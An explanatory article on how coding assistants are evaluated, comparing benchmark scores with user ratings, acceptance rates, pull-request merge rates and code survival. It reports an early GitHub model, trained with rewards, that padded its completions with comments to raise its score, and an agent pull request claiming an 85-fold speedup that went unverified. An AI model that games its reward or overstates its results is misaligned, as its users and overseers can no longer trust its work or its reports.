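| Fixing vaguely described issues | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
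| Research | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of work. The two measures differed most for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but 18 points behind in user preference.

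For each pair of models, Chen and colleagues summarise the table by correlating the differences in user preference with the differences in benchmark score. For the two Claude models the correlation is 0.66, so users tended to like Claude Sonnet 4 better in the kinds of work where it had gained most on the benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 the paper reports a weak negative correlation, given as −0.18 in the table and −0.11 in the text. Recalculating from the table's entries gives about +0.30 for this pair and 0.63 for the two Claude models, so at least one entry or the calculation is presumably wrong.

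These correlations are weak evidence because each is calculated from only seven points. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.66 from seven points has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, and one of −0.18 has an interval from about −0.8 to 0.7. These intervals overlap so much that the benchmarks may have tracked preferences equally well for both pairs. Removing a single row, the one for failed automated checks, also changes the recalculated correlation from +0.30 to −0.35.

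The individual rows are noisy too. Chen and colleagues required at least 35 ratings for each kind of work. Judging by the width of the overall intervals, 35 ratings per model would give a margin of error of about 13 points when comparing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4. Only two of the seven differences in ratings are larger than that. Users clearly preferred GPT-5 for failed checks and Claude Sonnet 4 for code from scratch. The "four of seven" count is therefore weaker evidence than the overall result, in which GPT-5 scored 14 points higher on average across the benchmarks but got significantly lower ratings.

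### Why did users like GPT-5 less?

In the sessions that users rated, those who got GPT-5 sent 13.5 messages on average, compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 users pushed code to a shared repository in 45% of sessions, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues think the GPT-5 users were giving up earlier.

That fits the lower ratings, but users complained less about GPT-5. A language model checked the messages in each session for signs of seven faults and found all seven less often with GPT-5. For instance, it found signs that the agent had misunderstood the request in 18% of GPT-5 sessions and 28% of Claude sessions, and signs of unfinished work in 35% and 46%. These lower counts are weak evidence that GPT-5's work was better, because someone who leaves early also writes fewer complaints. Still, GPT-5 may have made fewer mistakes, and people may have disliked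 something else about working with it.

When the agent showed its plan, users sent 13.2 messages on average instead of 19.2, and their ratings were, if anything, higher. (The paper's text calls this an increase, but its table shows a fall.) So a product's makers can't judge from the number of messages alone whether users are satisfied.

### Predicting the rating from the session

If a language model could read a session and predict the user's rating, researchers wouldn't need to ask. Chen and colleagues tried this with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. Each judge received the full record of a session and estimated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these estimates with those of three much simpler models, which they trained on real ratings using only 15 features of each session:

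- the tone of the user's messages (positive, negative or neutral), how many there were, and the kind of task
- signs of seven faults: misunderstanding the request, ignoring an instruction, too little analysis, too little testing, too little debugging, unfinished work, and adding things nobody asked for
- whether the session included each of five actions in Git, the version-control system: commit, push, pull, reset and rebase

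The best of the simple models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.29, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for the language-model judges. It was wrong by 1.0 stars on average, while the judges were wrong by 1.7 to 2.1. The tone of the messages and whether the session included a push contributed most to its predictions.

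The judges' error was larger partly because they rated more harshly than the users did, and o3 hardly ever gave five stars. The judges had not been told that most users rate generously, a pattern the simple models had learned from real ratings. Correlation ignores constant harshness, and by that measure the gap is small. The weakest simple model, a logistic regression, reached 0.24, barely ahead of Claude 4's 0.23.

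The simple models also used a language model, GPT-5-mini, which read the messages and filled in nine of the 15 features. The comparison suggests that language models are better at noting specific events in a session than at guessing how many stars the user will give. None of the methods predicts one person's rating well, since a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

### Liking a model and working faster with it

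A five-star rating given just after the agent stops doesn't show whether the model saved the user any time. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both. Its 243 participants, four fifths of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. A task counted as complete if the code passed hidden tests. Some participants had no AI, and the others had either autocomplete suggestions or a chat window, using one of two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama or GPT-3.5. The researchers added a group with GPT-4o later, so its members were not randomly assigned.

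The assistant had access to a task's description only if the participant typed it in, much as a real assistant has no access to a programmer's intentions. Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with the larger CodeLlama 64 less, those with GPT-4o 60 less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama 10 more. Only the GPT-3.5 difference is statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the others.

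Test scores did track usefulness here, at least roughly. The smaller CodeLlama had the lowest score on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems with tests, and it was the only model that didn't save time. But the time saved was not proportional to the score:

| Chat models compared | Improvement on HumanEval | Time saved by users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger CodeLlama over smaller CodeLlama | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
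| GPT-3.5 over larger CodeLlama | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, further gains in test scores may not make programmers faster. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the two intervals overlap a great deal. GPT-4o also saved no more time than GPT-3.5, but the tasks were so short that a better model had little room to help.

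The results by type of task point to another reason why scores and usefulness diverge. AI cut the time for data-manipulation tasks by 26% and for editing existing code by 17%, but participants with AI took 11% longer on algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but AI helped least on the kind of problem that makes up the benchmark.

Participants rated the larger CodeLlama 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness, averaged over autocomplete and chat, below the smaller CodeLlama at 4.2 and GPT-3.5 at 5.1. They also accepted only 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller CodeLlama and 15% for GPT-3.5, though the difference between the two CodeLlamas could be due to chance. So the larger CodeLlama seems to have saved people time while being the model they liked least. Users complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code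 or came in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. People noticed the extra wait, though it had no significant effect on how long tasks took in this study and hidden tests wouldn't measure it.

### Choosing between two completions

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from programmers working in their own editors. Their free extension for the editor VS Code shows two suggested completions, one above the other, each from a different model. The programmer can accept one, which counts as a vote for its model, or ignore both and keep typing. The extension shuffles the order and waits until both completions are ready, so neither position nor speed favours either model.

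In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. To turn these into a ranking, Chi and colleagues gave each model a strength $\beta$, chosen so that the probability of model $i$ beating model $j$ is as close as possible to the votes:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

The programmers' ranking of the models had almost no correlation with the rankings from three benchmarks that score code with tests or fixed answers. Those rank correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, but the correlation was 0.62 with the ranking for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat replies.

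Each comparison included at most ten models, so a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 or more. The models were also close in strength. The ranking had three tiers, and the five models in the middle tier were hard to tell apart, so small errors in either measure could reorder them. These limitations can't easily explain the whole result, because Chatbot Arena ranked many of the same models and agreed with Copilot Arena much better. Voters in both settings may value something the benchmarks don't measure, such as clear code.

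The kind of task probably matters as well. Only 18% of the tasks in Copilot Arena were algorithm problems of the sort found in many benchmarks. Chi and colleagues compared votes on these problems with votes on user interfaces and server code, and found that 31% of the head-to-head results between models changed substantially. Only 7% did when they compared Python with other programming languages. A benchmark may therefore need to cover several kinds of task, even if it tests only one language.

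Copilot Arena also has limitations. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, so people were mostly judging code they had read briefly and not yet run. Well under 1% of the 4.5 million suggestions led to a vote, and those votes show which of two completions looked better to people who wanted one of them.

### Live comparisons in 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and so is the practice of judging an assistant by single completions. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena's successor, has since launched Code Arena, a live comparison in which people vote between working apps and websites built by different models (InfoQ, 2025). In April, Arena (2026) published a leaderboard based on 231,158 votes, on which the top model scored 1548 and the eighth 1456. On Arena's scale, that 92-point gap means the top model would win about 63% of votes against the eighth.

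Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, resembles the OpenHands study more closely. It assigns each session a random model and estimates how much better or worse that model does than the average of the pool. It uses five signals instead of votes. Three come from users: whether they mark a task as a success, whether they praise the work more than they complain, and whether the agent responds well to their corrections. The other two measure how the agent handles failed commands and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. In one week the site handled 160,480 tasks, about 26% of which were writing or debugging code.

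In October 2026, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at +20.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at +15.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol at +13.7%. Arena has not published a comparison with test scores. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark, ranks the same three models in a different order. It counts a task as passed only if the code is correct and meets the stated requirements of a simulated user, such as an explanation for a student. GPT-6 Astra passed 48% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 42% and Claude Opus 5.5 40%.

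Users again seem to prefer a model that scores lower, but the comparison is loose. Most of Agent Arena's tasks aren't coding, two of its five signals don't involve users' opinions, and the benchmark ran Claude Opus 5.5 at lower settings than Agent Arena did. Wang and colleagues also say that satisfying their simulated users doesn't prove a model will satisfy real ones.

Measures based on users' behaviour can also be flawed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the score for responding to corrections originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula at the end of September, nearly four months after the launch.

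### How far apart do two models have to be?

A simple model of preference helps to reconcile these results. Suppose that how much more programmers like one model than another depends partly on the difference in test scores and partly on everything else, such as speed, manner and fit with the work. Let $\Delta$ be the effect of the difference in test scores, and let $s$ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the effect of everything else. If the latter follows a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that programmers prefer the higher-scoring model is

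$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta$ is a quarter of $s$, the chance is 60%, not much better than a coin toss. When $\Delta$ is twice $s$, it is 98%. Test scores can thus be almost useless for choosing between the top few models and still be very reliable for ruling out weak ones.

The studies fit fairly well with the idea that large gaps in benchmark scores predict programmers' preferences better than small gaps do. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama on HumanEval, and people rated it more helpful and accepted three times as many of its suggestions. The larger CodeLlama scored only 19% higher than the smaller one, and people liked the larger one less. The benchmarks hardly predicted the order of the closely matched models in Copilot Arena.

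GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by an average of 14 points over seven benchmarks, but users did not prefer it. Users do seem to have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all seven kinds of work, although its benchmark lead was only about 5 points. Two models from the same company may work in similar ways, so they differ less in other respects and a small lead in ability is easier to notice. This is a guess based on one pair of models from the same company and one pair from different companies. Nobody has worked out how large a benchmark lead must be for programmers to notice it, and the answer probably varies by benchmark.

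A team choosing between two leading models would therefore learn more from a trial on its own work, with the model assigned at random as in the OpenHands study. But such a trial needs many ratings. With 150 ratings per model, Chen and colleagues could measure a difference in satisfaction to within about 6 to 8 percentage points. Measuring it to within 3 points would take roughly 600 to 1,000 ratings per model. If only one session in twenty gets a rating, that means at least 12,000 sessions with each model, which is practical for the company that runs the product but not for most of its customers.

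## What does an acceptance rate measure, and what does it miss?

Star ratings are scarce because users have to stop work to give them. Acceptances are plentiful, since a programmer who wants a suggestion has to accept it anyway and the software can log the event. Companies therefore often report an acceptance rate, but the name covers three different ratios:

- **accepted completions per completion shown**, for suggestions that appear while a programmer types
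- **accepted edits per edit proposed**, for agents that ask before they change a file
- **merged pull requests per request opened**, for finished work

GitHub's Copilot dashboard shows the share of code completions that programmers accept. Anthropic reports the share of proposed edits that they approve in its coding agent, Claude Code, and calls it the "suggestion accept rate". Suppose that in one week a programmer accepts 200 of 800 completions, approves 90 of 100 proposed edits and gets three of five pull requests merged. Her acceptance rate is 25% for completions, 90% for edits and 60% for pull requests. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells engineering analytics, points out that an engineer could also accept 200 generated lines while producing a 10-line pull request.

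Each ratio also depends on what goes into the denominator. According to *Cody metrics*, Sourcegraph counted a completion from its assistant Cody as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds or the user accepted it. Suppose 1,000 completions appear, the programmer accepts 200, and 400 others disappear in under 750 milliseconds because she keeps typing. The acceptance rate is 33% under this rule and 20% without it. Some studies of pull requests leave out those that are still open, while others count them as not merged.

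Some agents have no acceptance step. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent edits files without asking the user to accept each change. The sample record on that page lists 345 edits by the agent, 2,342 added lines and zero acceptances. Dividing acceptances by edits would give an acceptance rate of 0%, even though the programmer may have been happy with the work.

### How to raise the rate by showing less

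A completion tool can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when its confidence is low, or by suggesting only the next few words. In this invented example, the same assistant has 1,000 opportunities to make a suggestion under each of three settings. "Useful characters" are those the programmer needed and kept.

| | Original setting | Only confident suggestions | Only short suggestions |
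|---|---|---|---|
| Completions shown | 800 | 300 | 800 |
| Completions accepted | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Useful characters per accepted completion | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Useful characters in total | 12,000 | 7,200 | 6,400 |

Both changes lift the rate from 25% to 40%, and both cut the useful code by at least 40%. The total depends on a product of three terms, of which the acceptance rate is only the middle one:

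$$\frac{\text{useful characters}}{\text{opportunity}} = \frac{\text{shown}}{\text{opportunity}} \times \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{shown}} \times \frac{\text{useful characters}}{\text{accepted}}.$$

Cognition's *The Golden Metrics* recommends a measure of this kind, characters per opportunity, and claims that Copilot's 30% acceptance rate looked good partly because Copilot made fewer suggestions. Cognition sells a competing product, so its account isn't neutral. Cognition also argues that a company can't improve the measure much without improving the product. That claim is too strong, because longer, wordier suggestions would also raise the measure.

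Showing fewer suggestions is sometimes an improvement, though. Mozannar and colleagues' method picked out a quarter of suggestions to hide, about 95% of them unwanted. If programmers accepted 25% of all suggestions, hiding that quarter would raise the rate to about 32% and lose only one accepted suggestion in twenty. Programmers would also have fewer useless suggestions to check. A reader can't tell this change from the harmful ones in the table by the rate alone.

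### Acceptance and the feeling of being productive

In early 2022, when Copilot was a free technical preview, its makers wanted to know which usage measure best reflected its value. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses with four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

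The researchers compared the productivity score with many measures of how programmers used Copilot. Some were counts, such as accepted characters per hour. Others tracked persistence, meaning whether an accepted completion was still unchanged, or mostly unchanged, after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes or ten minutes. Users accepted 27% of the completions shown, and this acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24. Every persistence measure had a lower correlation, and the correlation was generally lower for longer intervals. The researchers suspect that after a while programmers think of the code as their own and no longer credit or blame Copilot for what happens to it.

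That result was useful at the time because it suggested that a company could monitor a completion tool without following each suggestion through the file. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the score. The study also compared people rather than versions of Copilot. People who already liked the tool may have accepted more of its suggestions, and in that case raising the rate wouldn't make anyone feel more productive. The rate was also higher for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript. The researchers, who all worked at GitHub, recommended the rate only for coarse monitoring. Adding other measures, such as the number of completions shown per hour, improved the prediction slightly.

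Later studies give better evidence that acceptance rates track perceived productivity than that they track output. Among the three models that offered autocomplete in *The RealHumanEval*, those with higher acceptance rates were also rated more helpful, but they didn't always save more time. METR's 2025 trial is a stronger reason for caution. Developers in the trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so a measure that tracks perceived productivity could rise while actual productivity falls.

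### A repair agent at Meta

When a test fails in merged code at Meta, a rule-based bot looks for the change that caused the failure and assigns the problem to somebody. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent added to this process to attempt the repair. It uses Meta's Llama models and 15 tools for tasks such as searching code, editing files and running tests. An engineer sees its patch only after the broken test passes, a judge model approves the patch, and other automated checks pass.

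From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 changes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged ("landed," in Meta's terms) 405. The merged changes were 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

These figures leave out every failure for which the agent produced no patch fit to publish. In an offline test on 123 past failures, the agent's patch passed the tests 42.3% of the time. If it did equally well in production, at most 11% of the failures it attempted led to a landed change. The share was probably lower, because the judge and the other checks removed some of the patches that passed.

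It's unclear how strict the judge was. The researchers tested it on 244 patches that engineers had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Based on the counts in their table, 87% of the patches it approved were acceptable, but the labels are reversed in their text, which would make the share about 29%.

The 25.5% that Maddila and colleagues report isn't directly comparable with the 22% and 21% that earlier studies reported for code completions, because the completion rates include untested suggestions, whereas the agent's patches had already passed three checks. They take the comparison as a good sign because repairing a broken test is much harder than completing a line, but filtering alone can make a large difference. If a completion tool dropped half of its suggestions, all of them ones that users would have ignored, its acceptance rate would double from 22% to 44%.

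Accepting a completion is also a different decision from landing a patch. A programmer accepts a completion with one keystroke and can delete it a moment later, so she may accept one that is only nearly right. Landing a patch puts it into code that other people depend on, which calls for more care and would lower the rate even if the patches were as good as the completions. A completion also appears in front of the person typing, while nobody reviewed a fifth of the agent's changes. Meta later gave engineers incentives to review more AI-written code, which could change the land rate even if the agent stayed the same.

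Many changes also went unused for reasons largely unrelated to the patch. The researchers sorted 100 comments from engineers by theme. In 47 of them, engineers complained that somebody had already fixed the test or that the test failed at random. Another 19 described partly correct patches that engineers found useful, often as a starting point for their own fix. The comments were not a random sample, so these proportions don't carry over to all the changes that failed to land. Still, the 25.5% probably understates how often the agent's work helped.

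### Merge rates on public projects

Published merge rates for agents' pull requests range from about 40% to 95%. PR Arena, a public website that Willison described in *aavetis/PRarena* (2025), tracks each agent's success rate, and research papers report many more rates. Hua (2026) reports the highest recent rates in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, using public pull requests written with Claude Code. Rates at the low end come from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), and from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examines agents' attempts to make software faster.

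| Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in any public repository, 2026 (Hua) | About 92% to 95% within seven days |
| Five agents in projects with over 100 stars, up to July 2025 (Ehsani and colleagues) | 71.5% of those opened |
| Agents in projects with at least 500 stars (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*) | 61% of those closed |
| Performance fixes by six agents in projects with over 100 stars (Qi and colleagues) | 57% of those closed |

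In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 59% of Claude Code's pull requests. Newer models may well account for some of the rise to more than 90% in Hua's study, but the two samples are also very different. About two thirds of the pull requests in that study were in repositories that belonged to the person who opened them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no significant change in merge rates from one quarter to the next across all agents. Claude, Copilot and Devin had higher merge rates in the last quarter than in the first, while Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates then.

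An agent's merge rate may depend partly on who opens its pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues found the lowest merge rates for Copilot (43%) and Devin (54%). Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, notes that these two agents work through bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may have checked the code first and discarded failed attempts, which would then be missing from the merge rate. In 317 projects that received work from both agents and people, owners or members launched 44% of the agents' pull requests and 28% of the human ones. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) found that the merge rate also rises with human involvement in the commits. It was about 48% when the agent worked alone, 64% when a person committed code that the agent had written, and 82% when the commits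 named a person as both author and committer.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Among agent pull requests that got any review, AI agents were the only reviewers of 58% and people were the only reviewers of 8%, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the pull requests on which only review bots had commented and 68% of those on which only people had. Human review may make a merge more likely, but people also tend to comment on work they want, while bots comment on everything.

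*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests and found that their authors had merged 95% of them and that 90% had no approval from any other account. In Russo's data, 58% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened.

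Whether such a merge counts as independent acceptance depends on who the author is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that if the agent is the author, the person who launched it is a separate reviewer, but if the agent is a tool, that person is approving their own work. Either way, the merge records that one developer considered the job finished, which is much less than METR asked its maintainers to judge.

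Acceptance also depends heavily on the project. Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for agents' performance fixes rose from 33% to 84% as the share of other agent pull requests the repository had previously merged increased. They found hardly any difference in content or tests between merged and rejected fixes. Russo estimates that differences between repositories account for 27% of the variation in whether agents' pull requests are rejected, compared with 13% for human ones. An agent that people use mostly in repositories that readily merge agents' pull requests will therefore have a high merge rate whatever the quality of its code.

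A merge rate can also be too close to its ceiling to reveal a better model. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 until 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Five ordinary model upgrades did not raise the merge rate either.

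Hua thinks the most likely explanation is that the older model could already do the work developers give it. That's plausible, but when people merge more than nine in ten of their own pull requests, a better model can't raise the rate much, even if it saved them time or produced cleaner code. Hua also found no significant change in measures with more room to improve, such as merging within an hour and failed automated checks. None of these covers readability or how much the developer had to correct along the way.

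A low merge rate is also hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

### What happens before and after the click

Programmers accept suggestions for different reasons. Mozannar and colleagues' participants sometimes accepted a suggestion so they could read it properly, and the programmer in the tribe-recognition example accepted hers to repair it. An acceptance rate counts both the same as accepting finished code. Anthropic states that its count of accepted lines does not track later deletions.

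People also accept code without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This isn't an acceptance rate for code, because the prompts also cover commands, most of them probably routine and safe. But a rate that high tells us little about any one edit. Anthropic responded by making auto mode, which lets the agent work with far fewer interruptions, the default on most of its plans. When an agent edits without a prompt, no human decision is available to count, so the edit ratio loses much of its meaning.

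An acceptance rate can leave out suggestions that are too slow to be shown. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, Copilot abandoned a request if the developer had moved on before the model was ready. Suppose a slower model has 1,000 opportunities to suggest code and delivers 400 completions in time, of which the programmer accepts 100. A faster model with the same number of opportunities delivers 800, and she accepts 200. Both models have an acceptance rate of 25%, although the faster one helped twice as often. To detect the difference, a company has to record the share of opportunities that led to a completion on screen.

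A rejected suggestion can also be useful. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, gives the example of a developer who uses a suggestion to think a problem through and then writes something else. The 19 comments at Meta about partly correct patches show that this happens with whole repairs. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens with completions, and it would be hard to measure from logs, because developers keep typing whether they borrow an idea from the suggestion or ignore it.

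Once the software has logged an acceptance, faults found later don't change it. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 performance fixes that projects had accepted and merged, all of which had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the improvement they claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and not random. In the paper's example pull request, Devin claimed an 85-fold speedup, and a maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours after the request opened, though nobody had reported re-running the measurement.

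### GitHub starts counting what stays

GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published by October 2025, says the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers' feedback suggested weren't what they needed. It now also tracks the characters from accepted suggestions that stay in the final code.

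The new measure deals with the short-suggestion problem. In the invented table, switching to short suggestions raises the acceptance rate but nearly halves the retained characters. The new measure also excludes code that a programmer accepts and then deletes. Its use is slightly at odds with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that persistence predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did. But they were studying which programmers felt productive, while GitHub was choosing between models, and a measure that short suggestions can inflate is much riskier for that purpose.

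For its new completion model, GitHub reports 20% more accepted and retained characters, a 12% higher acceptance rate and 35% less delay. If both increases are relative and Copilot showed as many completions as before, each accepted completion left about 7% more characters in the code on average ($1.20/1.12 \approx 1.07$). Outsiders can't check this estimate because the post doesn't give the starting values, the number of completions shown or how long a character must stay to count as retained. GitHub says it releases a model only when improvements are statistically significant in live use.

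Counting characters has its own bias towards longer code. Excluding the import line and line breaks, the version of `same_customer` shown earlier that calls the existing helper has 75 characters, and the version that repeats the helper's work has 109. If a programmer kept either one unchanged, the longer version would score about 45% higher, even though a reviewer would send it back. GitHub had a similar problem when an early version of its model, trained with rewards, padded its completions with comments. GitHub now penalises unnecessary comments and watches several measures together, including the share of opportunities that lead to a suggestion and the delay before the suggestion appears.

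## What do code survival and later edits measure, and what do they miss?

GitHub's count of retained characters is one version of code survival, the share of the assistant's code still present at a stated later point. Survival measured at the commit depends mostly on the programmer who asked for the code, but survival measured after the merge also depends on everyone else who works on the project and on what the project turns out to need.

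### From the agent's draft to the commit

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code. The 589 users worked in more than 700 public repositories and had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. To find out what happened to an agent's code, the researchers, based at Stanford, replayed its edits one at a time and tagged every line it added. They then compared the agent's last version of each file with the version that the user committed. This gives two rates:

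$$\text{coding efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent's lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}, \qquad \text{code survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent's lines in the commit}}{\text{agent's lines in its last version}}.$$

The first was 59.4%. The second was higher, at 65.4%, because it leaves out lines that the agent replaced itself before it finished. The table shows what happened to 100 lines of agent-written code, for all the sessions measured and for two kinds of session. In "shared" sessions, the user and the agent both wrote part of the committed code. In the other kind, which the researchers call vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code.

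| What happened to 100 lines | All | Shared | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user committed them unchanged | 59 | 56 | 65 |
| The agent rewrote them | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| The user dropped them | 30 | 32 | 27 |
| The user wrote over them (the remainder) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The split is approximate. The two published rates imply that agents rewrote about nine lines in 100, slightly more than the table shows.

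Users overwrote very few lines themselves. They often asked the agent to make changes instead, and Baumann and colleagues say this is typically why an agent rewrites its own code. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, based on a language model's labels of their messages. A product that counts only users' own typing as post-acceptance edits will therefore miss many of their corrections.

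The 59.4% is probably too high for agent-written code in general. If a user abandons a session's output entirely, the log never reaches the repository, so the dataset doesn't include that session. The calculation also leaves out the quarter of sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, although the agent may have drafted code in them that the user threw away. If the missing sessions accounted for one in ten of all agent-written lines, the true figure would be about 53%. A smaller error lowers the figure, because the method counts the agent's code as dropped if a user moves it to another file or reworks it. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

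Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026, to 59.4% by September. Better models may explain part of the rise, but the dataset also more than tripled in size and came to include more users of other agents. The researchers calculated the rates only from the 47.7% of sessions whose lines they could match clearly to a commit.

### Why higher survival can mean less checking

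Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% in shared ones. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent did better work when it had the task to itself, because vibe-coded commits also introduced the most security warnings per line. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for shared commits and 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. A warning doesn't always indicate something an attacker could exploit, and a third of all the warnings came from a single rule about automated workflows.

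Less checking would explain both results. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, of which 70 are fit to keep. If a user reads them all and removes the bad ones, 70% of the code survives. If she reads only half and commits the rest unread, she keeps 35 good lines from the half she read and all 50 from the other half, so 85% of the code survives, including 15 bad lines.

There are other possible explanations for the higher rate. People may give an agent the whole job when the job is easy or the project matters little. The grouping also depends partly on the outcome. A user who replaces more than a few of the agent's lines with her own moves the session out of the vibe-coding group, so the sessions left in it are ones where people mostly let the agent's code stand. Those users weren't simply accepting everything, though, because they pushed back about as often as users in shared sessions. Baumann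 and colleagues warn against reading the higher rate as proof of better code.

Survival also doesn't measure what the surviving code cost to produce. The median vibe-coding session used $2.71 of computing per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for the median shared session.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Once code is in the shared project, researchers usually measure how long each line lasts before somebody first changes or deletes it. Many lines are still untouched when the study ends, including some added only recently. Statisticians call these observations censored, meaning that researchers know only how long each line has lasted so far.

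A survival curve takes account of this by using each line only for the period in which researchers could observe it. In the standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the share of lines surviving past time $t$ is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of lines changed at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still untouched and under observation just before it.

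In a sample of ten lines, somebody changes two on day 10, so the survival curve falls to 80%. On day 30 the records end for three untouched lines, because they joined the project later than the others. Five lines are still under observation, and on day 60 somebody changes one of them. The curve falls to $0.8 \times 4/5 = 64\%$. Treating the three censored lines as permanent survivors would give 70%, and excluding them would give 57%.

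A hazard ratio compares two such groups. Suppose people change 2 in every 1,000 untouched human-written lines each day, and 1.6 in every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines. The hazard ratio for agents' code is $1.6/2 = 0.8$. A ratio below 1 means agents' code lasts longer than human code. If these rates stay constant, about 74% of the human lines and 79% of the agents' lines will still be untouched after 150 days.

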